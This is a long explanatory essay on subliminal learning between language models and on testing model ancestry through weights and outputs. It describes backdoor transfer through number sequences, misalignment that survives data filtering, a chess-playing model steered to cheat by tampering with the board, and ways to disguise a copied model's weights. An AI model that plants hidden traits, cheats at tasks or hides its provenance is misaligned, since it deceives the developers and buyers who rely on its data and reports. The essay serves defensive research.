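Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and later papers usually introduce it with their owl example. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes the example. The teacher is a language model told in its system prompt that it loves owls. Researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining replies. The fine-tuning data includes neither the system prompt nor the word "owl", but the student answers "owl" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

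*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes the same result with a teacher whose preference for owls came from fine-tuning rather than a system prompt. Teachers can also pass on harmful traits. According to Askin and colleagues, the original experiments included misaligned teachers, and students trained on their numbers, code or written reasoning became misaligned too.

Amjith and colleagues cite one team that traced the signal to rare places in a number sequence where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Hiding those places from the student during training removed most of the effect. Another team found that making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087", which there would be no reason to filter out of a list of numbers. The team also found that putting "087" in a prompt could make the model favour owls.

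A student may not pick up exactly the same trait its teacher had. Amjith and colleagues also used teachers whose system prompts told them to hate something. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-hating teachers named a cat in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and much more often than the original model (8%). These students had apparently picked up the teacher's focus on cats but not its dislike of them. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. An investigator who finds an odd fixation in a product therefore cannot assume that the teacher had the same attitude.

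### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. Its core follows from two equations in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose both models start from base weights θ₀, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let f(x, θ) stand for a model's outputs on an input x. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs are approximately

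f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + JΔ.

The student starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the student's weights change by

s ≈ ηJᵀJΔ.

The dot product of Δ and s is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction, and negative if they point in opposite directions. Here it is

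Δ · s ≈ ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The last expression contains a squared length, which cannot be negative, so for any input the student's step may be at right angles to the teacher's change but cannot point away from it. A list of numbers can therefore pull the student towards the teacher, just as a conversation about owls can, as long as the change affects the teacher's outputs on that list.

The argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Two models with different base weights give different outputs for many reasons unrelated to owls, and the same weight may have a different function in each. The argument also assumes that Δ is small, and it covers only one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs. Real students take many steps, often on text sampled from the teacher.

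Moving towards the teacher's weights does not guarantee that the student acquires the trait, either. If the teacher gained its trait in a single small gradient step, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so the student's step should not weaken the trait. After longer training, Δ also contains other changes, and this guarantee no longer holds.

In the original owl experiment, the teacher's weights did not change, because its preference came from a system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal signals, and that the student learns a similar vector. This makes the prompted teacher resemble one with slightly altered weights, but the derivation is still not a proof for the prompted case.

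An experiment with small image classifiers gives the argument some direct support. Li and colleagues describe a teacher model that learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has a few extra outputs that nobody trains. A student model with the same starting weights learns to copy only those extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognises digits much better than chance.

Zhang and Chen, who mainly study quantum models, ran similar tests on ordinary networks. Transfer was strong at first but weakened once the teacher had moved far from the starting point it shared with the student, which fits the small-change assumption. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals while still reading digits correctly, then had students copy only the teachers' digit scores. A narrow, simple network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, but two networks designed for images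 picked up essentially none. This is consistent with the inequality, which only rules out movement in the wrong direction.

### A backdoor and a habit of cheating

A fondness for owls is simple enough to put in a system prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits, including a backdoor, could pass through unrelated data.

The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to reply in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then had this teacher model continue lists of numbers, and kept the roughly 90,000 answers that were most characteristic of it. The answers contained no names and no French. Three student models trained on these answers replied in French to an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, and to 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. They also replied in French to 20.2%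 of prompts with female names that the teacher had never seen in training, so they had learned something more general than a list of names.

The students were still far less reliable than their teachers, which replied in French 95.5% of the time. Two students replied in French about 15% and 17% of the time, but the third did so 39% of the time.

In the cheating experiment, the researchers used a steering vector to make a larger Qwen model, the teacher, cheat at chess. The model plays against a chess program that it can beat only by tampering with the game, such as by overwriting the board position. Students trained on 100,000 of the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2% of games, while the original model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Students of teachers without the cheating vector tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself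 make a model cheat. Each student played only 64 games, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be chance.

Another experiment was closer to ordinary practice. A teacher model that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and the researchers removed anything related to counting or spelling. Students trained on the remaining answers also became better at counting letters.

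| Trait | Comparison | Student | Teacher | How the student learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French replies to female names | 0.0% (male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% | Teacher's probabilities, adapter on attention layers only |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | Nearly always | Teacher's probabilities, ordinary adapter |
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% (original model) | 44.1% | 97.6% | Teacher's written answers, ordinary adapter |
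| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% | Teacher's written answers, adapter on attention layers only |

The special training matters when judging the risk. In the main backdoor experiment and the chess experiment, the students learned from both the numbers and the probabilities the teacher assigned to its top 32 choices at each position. Those probabilities give a student much more information than a single number does. The backdoor students also used a LoRA adapter only on the attention layers, the parts of a model that connect each word to the others. Dubiński and colleagues say that developers do not normally restrict adapters this way. When they put an adapter of the same size on all the main layers, the French rate never rose above 1%.

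The backdoor could pass through plain numbers too, but this took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. A student trained on them replied in French to 17% of prompts with female names shortly before the end of training, and to 8.5% at the end.

The strongest results relied on the teacher's probabilities. A developer who can obtain these usually has the teacher's weights or a close arrangement with its host, and so probably knows which model it is. Buyers of finished text may not know who or what wrote it, so the letter-counting result, which needed only filtered text, is more worrying for them.

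### Whether full fine-tuning prevents it

Most of these experiments trained students with LoRA adapters. Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning was an artifact of that method. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion weights) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). They trained students on 10,000 number sequences, varying the adapter's rank (its capacity to change the model) but keeping the learning rate fixed. The effect was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks, and weak again at high ranks. It disappeared when they trained all of Qwen's weights.

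They also found that the effect depended heavily on the system prompt. They trained the students with Qwen's default prompt, which names Qwen and its maker. With an adapter of rank 64, a student of an owl-loving teacher mentioned owls in 21.4% of its answers with the default prompt, compared with 1.3% for the original model. The figure fell to 1.6% with a prompt that named ChatGPT and to 1.0% with an empty prompt. When the researchers switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", students that had picked up a preference for cats or eagles still showed most of it.

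Nief and colleagues saw this as a sign of fragility, and it does suggest that an application developer who writes a new system prompt might accidentally suppress an inherited trait. But a tester who used a different prompt could also miss the trait.

Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Then, in October, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer could happen under full fine-tuning. They used plain gradient descent to update all the weights of Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million weights that had not been trained to follow instructions. This showed that transfer can happen without LoRA, but Pythia-160M is more than 40 times smaller than Nief and colleagues' Qwen model, so it was still unclear whether full fine-tuning allows transfer in models of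 a more useful size.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) largely settled that question in November by returning to Qwen2.5-7B in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Low-rank adapters need a higher learning rate than high-rank ones. When the researchers chose the best rate for each rank, the low-rank adapters transferred the trait most strongly, and the peak at middle ranks disappeared. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

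Repeating the data did not have the same effect. Students with high-rank adapters still showed less of the preference after 40 passes over 10,000 sequences than after two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that a student can memorise a small set of examples one by one, but that as the set grows, it becomes simpler to learn whatever produced them, including the teacher's preference.

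Nief and colleagues were therefore right that the training method makes a large difference, but wrong that the effect is specific to LoRA. Full fine-tuning offers some protection when a developer uses a few thousand examples from one teacher, but much less with hundreds of thousands, which is not an unusual amount of model-written data.

### Transfer between different models

Under the derivation, a trait should pass easily only between models with the same base weights, and much of the evidence is consistent with this. Dubiński and colleagues' Qwen letter-counting teacher had no measurable effect on a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family, which counted correctly 9.8% of the time before training and 9.5% after. The original experiments also showed no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

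Tang and colleagues searched for weaker effects by training thousands of small students with many settings. They compared Pythia models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. They then counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
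|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a separate family | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so a common start is not strictly necessary. But the medians cover only the students that beat every control, so a typical student of a different model would have gained less. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

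Sharing initial weights here is a weaker condition than sharing a base model. Two Pythia models that start with the same random weights but are trained on their data in different orders have different weights when fine-tuning begins. Only the top row of the table matches the situation in the derivation.

Traits may also pass between these small models differently than between larger ones. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number appeared. In Pythia models, this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, so these frequencies carried much of the signal. In OLMo models with about a billion weights, it kept only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

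Even the records for these research models contained a mistake. Some of the published Pythia models were supposed to have different initial weights, but Tang and colleagues found that the weights were the same, so the team had to retrain two models. Anyone who trusted the labels would have mistaken transfer between models with the same initial weights for transfer between models with different ones.

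Together, these studies show that neither LoRA nor a shared base is essential for transfer, but that having both makes it much easier. They do not show how often transfer happens in commercial training, where a developer mixes data from many sources. Most of the experiments also involved simple preferences. A dangerous trait might need much more data to pass between unrelated models, or might not pass at all.

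### Undoing misalignment with an aligned teacher

If a bad teacher model can spoil a student through harmless-looking data, a good one might be able to repair the student. Askin and colleagues tested both effects in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The student either trained on the teacher's written answers, matched the teacher's full probabilities for each word of those answers, or wrote its own answers while the teacher scored each word.

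Researchers started with misaligned teacher models and had another model remove any of the teachers' answers that looked unsafe. In later tests of one Llama model with 8 billion weights, 6.7% of answers were misaligned before training, compared with 83.3% for the teachers. Students trained on the remaining answers fell between the two.

| How the student learned | After varied prompts | After maths problems |
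|---|---|---|
| Teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Maths problems passed on much less misalignment than varied prompts, although there were more than six times as many of them. In a further test, students learned the teacher's probabilities for each word of correct reference solutions that the teacher had not written. They still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. The solutions contained nothing misaligned, so the misalignment could only have come from the teacher's probabilities.

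Askin and colleagues then trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher. All three methods brought misalignment back close to its original level, whereas the misaligned teachers had never made students quite as misaligned as themselves. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference, since it gives students aligned behavior to return to.

The repair did not always depend on hidden signals. When the aligned teacher wrote sensible answers to questions about medicine or money, the student could have learned from the good examples. Askin and colleagues found better evidence of hidden signals in a harder test. They used the same harmful data that had misaligned the students but had an aligned teacher supply the probabilities, and the students still improved.

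These results are encouraging for a developer that has inherited a misaligned model, especially if the developer can identify an aligned model from the same base to use as the teacher. But the tests did not cover backdoors, and they could have missed other hidden behaviour, as could the tests that showed apparent recoveries from emergent misalignment.

### What a buyer of training data needs to know

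Reading the data, or paying someone to filter it, catches only part of the problem. Feng and colleagues describe datasets of ordinary written answers by teachers that favoured something, such as the United Kingdom. The datasets' creators had removed every direct reference to it and used a language model to look for subtler hints, telling it exactly what the teacher favoured. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Later researchers found faint traces in the text that people and models could often recognise, which may be why this preference, unlike the owl one, passed fairly easily between different model families. The filter failed even though its designers knew what to look for, which a data buyer would not know.

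A model can also pass on a preference by helping to select training data, without writing any of it. Feng and colleagues scored pairs of existing answers by how much a system prompt about loving owls strengthened a model's preference for the better answer. They then trained a student model on the highest-scoring pairs, and it came to favour owls. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used models in a broadly similar way to judge answers or help select text, though nobody has shown that either model picked up a hidden preference as a result.

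A dataset would be hard to certify as safe the way a laboratory certifies a drum of glycerine. The same 25,800 number sequences had almost no effect on one student and a large effect on another, though only the training method differed. A seller could test the data on its own model, find nothing, and honestly report this to a buyer whose model would pick up the trait.

Testing the finished student is more promising, especially for a developer that holds the weights. In an earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), Feng followed a fully fine-tuned student during training. For the first thousand steps the student almost never named a cat as its favourite animal, but the probability it gave to the word "cat" rose steadily from the beginning, so someone who looked only at its answers would have missed the change. Amjith and colleagues worked out which words a LoRA adapter's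 changes would make more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student they trained, without access to the training data. They trained each student to acquire one simple trait, though, so the method might work less well on a model that has learned thousands of things.

None of these tests would show where a trait came from. To trace it, a developer needs a record of the models that wrote, scored or selected the data. The record should give each model's exact version and size, because two models with the same family name may have different base weights. The developer could then check whether its own model shares a base with any of them, and test more thoroughly if it does. The record should also include any system prompt or fine-tuning. In the owl experiment, an accurate label that gave only the model's name would not have helped, because the teacher and the student were the same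 model and the preference came from the prompt.

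## Comparing weights in the Pangu and Solar Open disputes

A developer can check whether two public models share a base by comparing their weights. In the Pangu and Solar Open disputes, outsiders used such comparisons to accuse a company of presenting a descendant of someone else's model as its own work. One accuser apologised two days later, while the other dispute never reached a clear end.

### Why a descendant's weights resemble its parent's

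Developers normally set a new model's weights to small random numbers before training it. Two models that start separately therefore have unrelated weights, even if they learn the same skills. Fine-tuning usually changes most of the parent model's weights only slightly.

The simplest ancestry test lists two models' weights in the same order and measures the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated lists whose entries scatter around zero. *modelDNA* reports a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a compressed copy of it, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 scored 0.9998 against its parent.

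A recognisable trace of the parent model can also survive much longer training. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, point out that a developer can rearrange a model's weights in many ways without changing its answers. All these arrangements produce the same training error, so training is unlikely to move a model from one to another, and a descendant tends to keep its parent's arrangement.

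To check that their test was not just detecting similar training data, they trained four small models, using two random starts and two datasets. Only models with the same random start matched. A match is therefore evidence of a common starting point, but it does not show which model came first or whether both came from a third model.

### HonestAGI's case against Huawei

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub arguing that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

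The two models have different designs, so Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compared a summary of the weights. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. They calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's entries, which gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, stretched the shorter one if the models had different numbers of layers, and correlated the matching curves.

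The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, and averaged 0.927. For most other pairs among the 12 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also tested models with known parents, including one that Alibaba had made by "upcycling", or converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. Its curves still resembled its parent's, and the researchers suspected that Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B to make Pangu.

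Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this on 5 July. The lab said it had developed Pangu independently and had not simply continued training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It did say it had referred to other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

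That admission may explain why Huawei's code contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, which HonestAGI had found, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can use another developer's code without using that developer's weights.

HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. According to *modelDNA*, no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model of "unclear origin" in a February 2026 version of their paper.

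HonestAGI made a serious case. It used other models for comparison and showed that its method worked on known descendants. But 12 models give only 66 pairs to compare, and correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar training methods might explain some of the resemblance. Similar chemical reactions likewise produced related carcinogens in different companies' blood-pressure drugs.

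Later tests of HonestAGI's statistic had mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found that, on a benchmark of models with known origins, it identified 99.2% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that it was also high for independently developed models, while two other weight tests gave values near zero. The Pangu result is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it isn't proof.

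Yoon and colleagues also alleged that Huawei might have fabricated parts of its technical report. They wrote that the main contributors probably knew about misconduct, though a correlation between weights cannot show what anyone knew.

### How reordering or rescaling can hide a match

A company could disguise a copied model without retraining it. Suppose a layer sends signals through two channels to the next layer. The company can swap the channels and reorder the next layer's weights to match. The model still gives the same answers, but a test that compares weights position by position finds a much weaker match.

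In some parts of a model, someone can rescale the weights without changing the model's output, for example by doubling the weights that write a signal and halving those that read it. Doing this by a different amount in each layer would also distort HonestAGI's curves, because its method rescales each curve only as a whole.

Zhang and Goldstein try to reverse such changes. They start with each model's embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for every token. Using the tokens that both models share, they find the rotation that best lines up the two tables, then the reordering of channels closest to that rotation. The score c measures how close the two are. For unrelated models with n channels, the chance of a score at least this high is roughly at most

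p = n! × e^(−c²/2).

The factor n! is the number of possible orders, and corrects for having picked the best one.

In one test, they threw away the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 channels, and trained the model with a different set of tokens. After about 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the formula gave no significant match. After 12 billion, c had risen to 325.9. The natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,200, and c²/2 is about 53,100, so p was roughly e^(−47,900), or 10^(−20,800).

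If the test's assumptions hold, such a tiny number rules out coincidence, but the match could still come from a mislabelled file or from two models that started from the same random numbers.

Adding random noise to a model's weights does little to hide its ancestry. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights to Llama-3.2-3B, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve, but their alignment score stayed above 99% of its maximum.

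They acknowledge that more elaborate changes could still defeat their method. *modelDNA* combines four measures, three of which fail if someone reorders or rotates the weights. The fourth uses singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering or rotating the weights doesn't change these values, so if only they match, someone may have disguised the model.

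### The accusation against Upstage

In January 2026 the South Korean government was evaluating five teams in a competition to build the country's own large AI models. The rules required teams to train their models from scratch, and the government planned to eliminate one team that month. Upstage, one of the five, had entered a 100-billion-weight model called Solar Open 100B.

On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' normalisation layers. These layers keep the signals inside a model at a manageable size. Each layer has one weight per channel, and these weights usually start at 1.

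Upstage responded the next day with a public briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, also streamed on YouTube. Digital Today reports that chief executive Kim Sung-hoon disclosed training logs and checkpoints, and called the similarity a statistical illusion. Kim also said that Solar Open shared only about 80,000 of the 196,000 tokens in its vocabulary, or 41%, with GLM. He said tokenizers from the same family generally overlap by more than 70%.

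The vocabulary figure is weak evidence about the weights, because Zhang and Goldstein's experiment shows that a developer can replace a model's vocabulary and keep the rest. Kim also noted that the normalisation weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, and argued that the other 99.9996% was completely different. Ko had therefore compared only a tiny part of the model, but someone would have to compare the rest to know whether it differed.

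Ko had also questioned the origin of some of Upstage's code. Kim replied that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, as its licence allowed, and had since corrected the attribution. Like the Qwen notice in Huawei's code, this reuse is weak evidence of who trained the weights.

### How two unrelated lists can look 99% alike

Kim was right about the statistic. The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, a and b, is

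cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. Consider two short lists whose ups and downs are unrelated:

a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)

b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

The products add up to 1.21 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 4.00. The squares in each list add up to 4.04, so the cosine is 4.00 ÷ 4.04, or 0.99. Subtracting the mean of 1 from every entry leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The products of these entries add up to zero, so the cosine is now zero.

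The same thing happens with long lists. If the entries of two unrelated lists scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average product of matching entries is about 1 and the average square is about 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. The cosine is about 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99, because both lists consist mostly of the same constant. Subtracting each list's mean first turns the cosine into the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures whether the entries rise and fall together.

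Sionic AI later published its own correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which compared the normalisation weights again, this time with two other models as controls. These were INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model.

| Models compared | Cosine | Correlation after subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
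| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By Ko's original measure, Solar Open resembled Phi more closely than it resembled GLM. Once the means were subtracted, only the real descendant still matched. Each list has 4,096 entries, so chance would typically produce a correlation of about ±0.016 (1 ÷ √4,096).

Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. Layers in the same position had an average cosine similarity of 0.950, only slightly higher than the 0.940 for layers in different positions. If Upstage had copied GLM, layers in the same position should have been clearly more similar than the others.

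Fine-tuning can change a model's normalisation weights very little, as INTELLECT-3 shows. Its fine-tuning altered over 90% of these weights in the first three layers, but under 10% from the fourteenth layer on. The average change was about 0.0005 in the first layer and 0.000001 in a late one.

Sionic AI concluded that normalisation weights alone could not settle whether Solar Open derived from GLM, and recommended tests that cover more of the model. Yoon and colleagues had avoided these weights six months earlier because a copier could easily change them.

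By then the public dispute was over or nearly over. Ko apologised on 3 January, explaining that he had wanted to raise the matter quickly, before doing further checks, because of its national importance. South Korea's science minister thanked both chief executives and praised the public debate. KoreaTechDesk reported that the ministry would verify the model further before the January evaluation.

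### Controls, error rates and choosing the test first

Ko's mistake would have been easy to catch with one unrelated model as a control. Good controls should resemble the suspect in size and design, because models with similar designs may have similar statistics even when they are unrelated. It is also useful to test a known descendant, since a negative result is weak evidence if the test cannot recognise a real match.

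Controls also let researchers estimate a test's rate of false accusations. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, criticise most ancestry methods for relying on rules of thumb that do not control false attributions. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error, and its tool gives no firm verdict in borderline cases. The tool made no false accusations in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

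That is a good result, but even if the 107 comparisons were independent, it would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%. The comparisons reused many of the same models, so the real uncertainty is larger. *modelDNA* therefore describes a match only as "statistically consistent" with derivation and shows the scores of unrelated models beside it.

Even a test with a low error rate can mislead if investigators try many versions and report only the most striking result. They can choose among several kinds of weights, dozens of layers and various measures of similarity. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

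Investigators can avoid this by choosing the statistic and the threshold before they look at the suspect. Zhang and Goldstein derived their threshold from theory instead of adjusting it to fit known pairs. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) fixed their test questions before comparing any models' outputs. HonestAGI introduced its statistic in the same paper as its accusation, so a reader can't tell how many other statistics it tried first. An independent group could settle this concern by applying the published method, unchanged, to a larger set of unrelated models.

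### What training logs and checkpoints can prove

A weight test on a finished model can show that it does not match GLM or Qwen, but not that the developer trained it from scratch. Its parent may be a model that nobody compared it with, or the developer may have disguised the match. To prove a model's origin, a developer needs evidence from training.

A training log records the model's loss, or prediction error, during training. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss should start near the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size. For Solar Open, with about 196,000 tokens, that is about 12.2. A direct copy of a trained model would start much lower. If the developer had copied the inner layers but replaced the vocabulary, the loss might also start high, but it would probably fall unusually fast.

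Checkpoints allow stronger tests because they contain the weights. If Upstage had started with GLM's weights, Solar Open's earliest checkpoints should resemble GLM more than the finished model does, since later training would have moved its weights further from GLM's. Early checkpoints of a model trained from scratch should also do poorly on factual questions. When Wu and colleagues tested Pythia 0.7% of the way through training, the correct answer was among its 20 most likely tokens for only 2% of 121 factual questions.

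Someone could write a false log, just as drug suppliers falsified certificates, but a convincing series of checkpoints is much harder to fake. An inspector with the training data and settings can load one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training, and see whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. Repeating a few stretches chosen at random would take far less computing than training the whole model again. Watching a company present its records does not test them in this way, so a further review by the ministry was sensible even after Ko had apologised.

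Outsiders can use these records only if the developer keeps and shares them. Upstage could answer an accusation within a day because it had kept its logs and checkpoints. Similar records from Huawei, tested by an independent inspector, would be better evidence about Pangu than another correlation between the finished models.

Kim defined training from scratch as not using another model's trained weights, but considered borrowing design ideas acceptable. A model that meets this definition can still have ancestors through its training data, and *modelDNA* notes that weight tests cannot detect distillation.

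## Testing for ancestry when only a model's answers are available

Customers who rent a model, and usually regulators too, can only send it questions and read the answers, so they cannot compare its weights with another model's, as outsiders did in the Pangu and Solar Open disputes. Unless the ancestor's name leaks, as Kimi's did with Composer 2, they have to look for signs of ancestry in the answers.

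The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but an answer such as "I am Claude" or "I am Qwen" is weak evidence. It may come from the prompt rather than the weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) quotes the default system prompt of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". A company could put that sentence in front of any model, or change the name to its own brand. A model could also learn to call itself Claude from conversations with Claude in its training data, without inheriting any of Claude's weights.

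### Alice's training order and Bob's model

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a stronger test with two imaginary developers. Alice has trained a model and published its weights. Bob sells access to a model that Alice suspects he made from hers.

Training on a passage raises the probability a model assigns to it, but this effect fades as the model trains on other text. A finished model therefore retains later passages slightly better than earlier ones. The paper's title compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment that still shows traces of erased writing beneath newer text. If Bob started from Alice's weights, his model should also assign slightly higher probabilities to the passages she trained on later.

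Developers normally shuffle their training data into a random order, so an unrelated model can reflect Alice's order only by chance, even if its developer trained it on the same passages.

The null hypothesis, which Alice tries to reject, is that Bob's model is independent of her training run. She takes a random sample of n passages and notes each one's position t in her training order. She then obtains the probability B(x) that Bob's model gives to each passage x. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so she divides by R(x), the probability from an unrelated reference model. Her statistic is

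ρ = rank correlation between log(B(x) ÷ R(x)) and t.

A rank correlation, ρ, replaces the values in each list with their ranks and measures whether the ranks rise together. It is 1 if the two lists have the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Under the null hypothesis, ρ typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a ρ at least as high as Alice's.

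The real correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so Alice needs many passages. Suppose ρ is 0.01. With 100,000 passages, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.003, and the p-value is about 0.0008. With a million passages, the typical chance correlation falls to 0.001 and the p-value falls to about 10⁻²³.

### How well the training-order test worked

Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 25 of the Pythia models and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo models. They also compared six unrelated models, including Llama 3, with Pythia's training orders, and all of those p-values were above 0.1, as expected.

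The four weaker results all came from models with 1.4 billion weights. Further training had badly damaged three of these models, raising their prediction error on ordinary text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. Bob could perhaps hide a model's ancestry this way, but it would make the model much worse.

Extensive further training did not necessarily remove the signal. The researchers compared the data order of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, taken at step 70,000 of its training, with the same model at step 140,000. The p-value was still about 10⁻⁶⁶. This is encouraging for cases like Composer 2, although Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any model in these tests.

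The test also exposed a mislabelled model. Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on a full dataset and the other on the same dataset with duplicates removed. A popular model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, is labelled as the deduplicated version, but it matched the training order of the full dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and showed no match with the order of the deduplicated one.

An older test, which counts how often two models choose the same next token, can wrongly link independent models trained on similar data. It gave two independently trained Pythia models a similarity of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and its fine-tuned descendant. Kuditipudi and colleagues calculated that this method would have linked the two independent models with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The training-order test avoids this mistake because the two models were trained on their data in different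 orders.

The test can still fail to identify the exact parent. Pythia's developers used the same data order for models of several sizes, so a match with that order does not show which size Bob started from.

### When Alice can see only text

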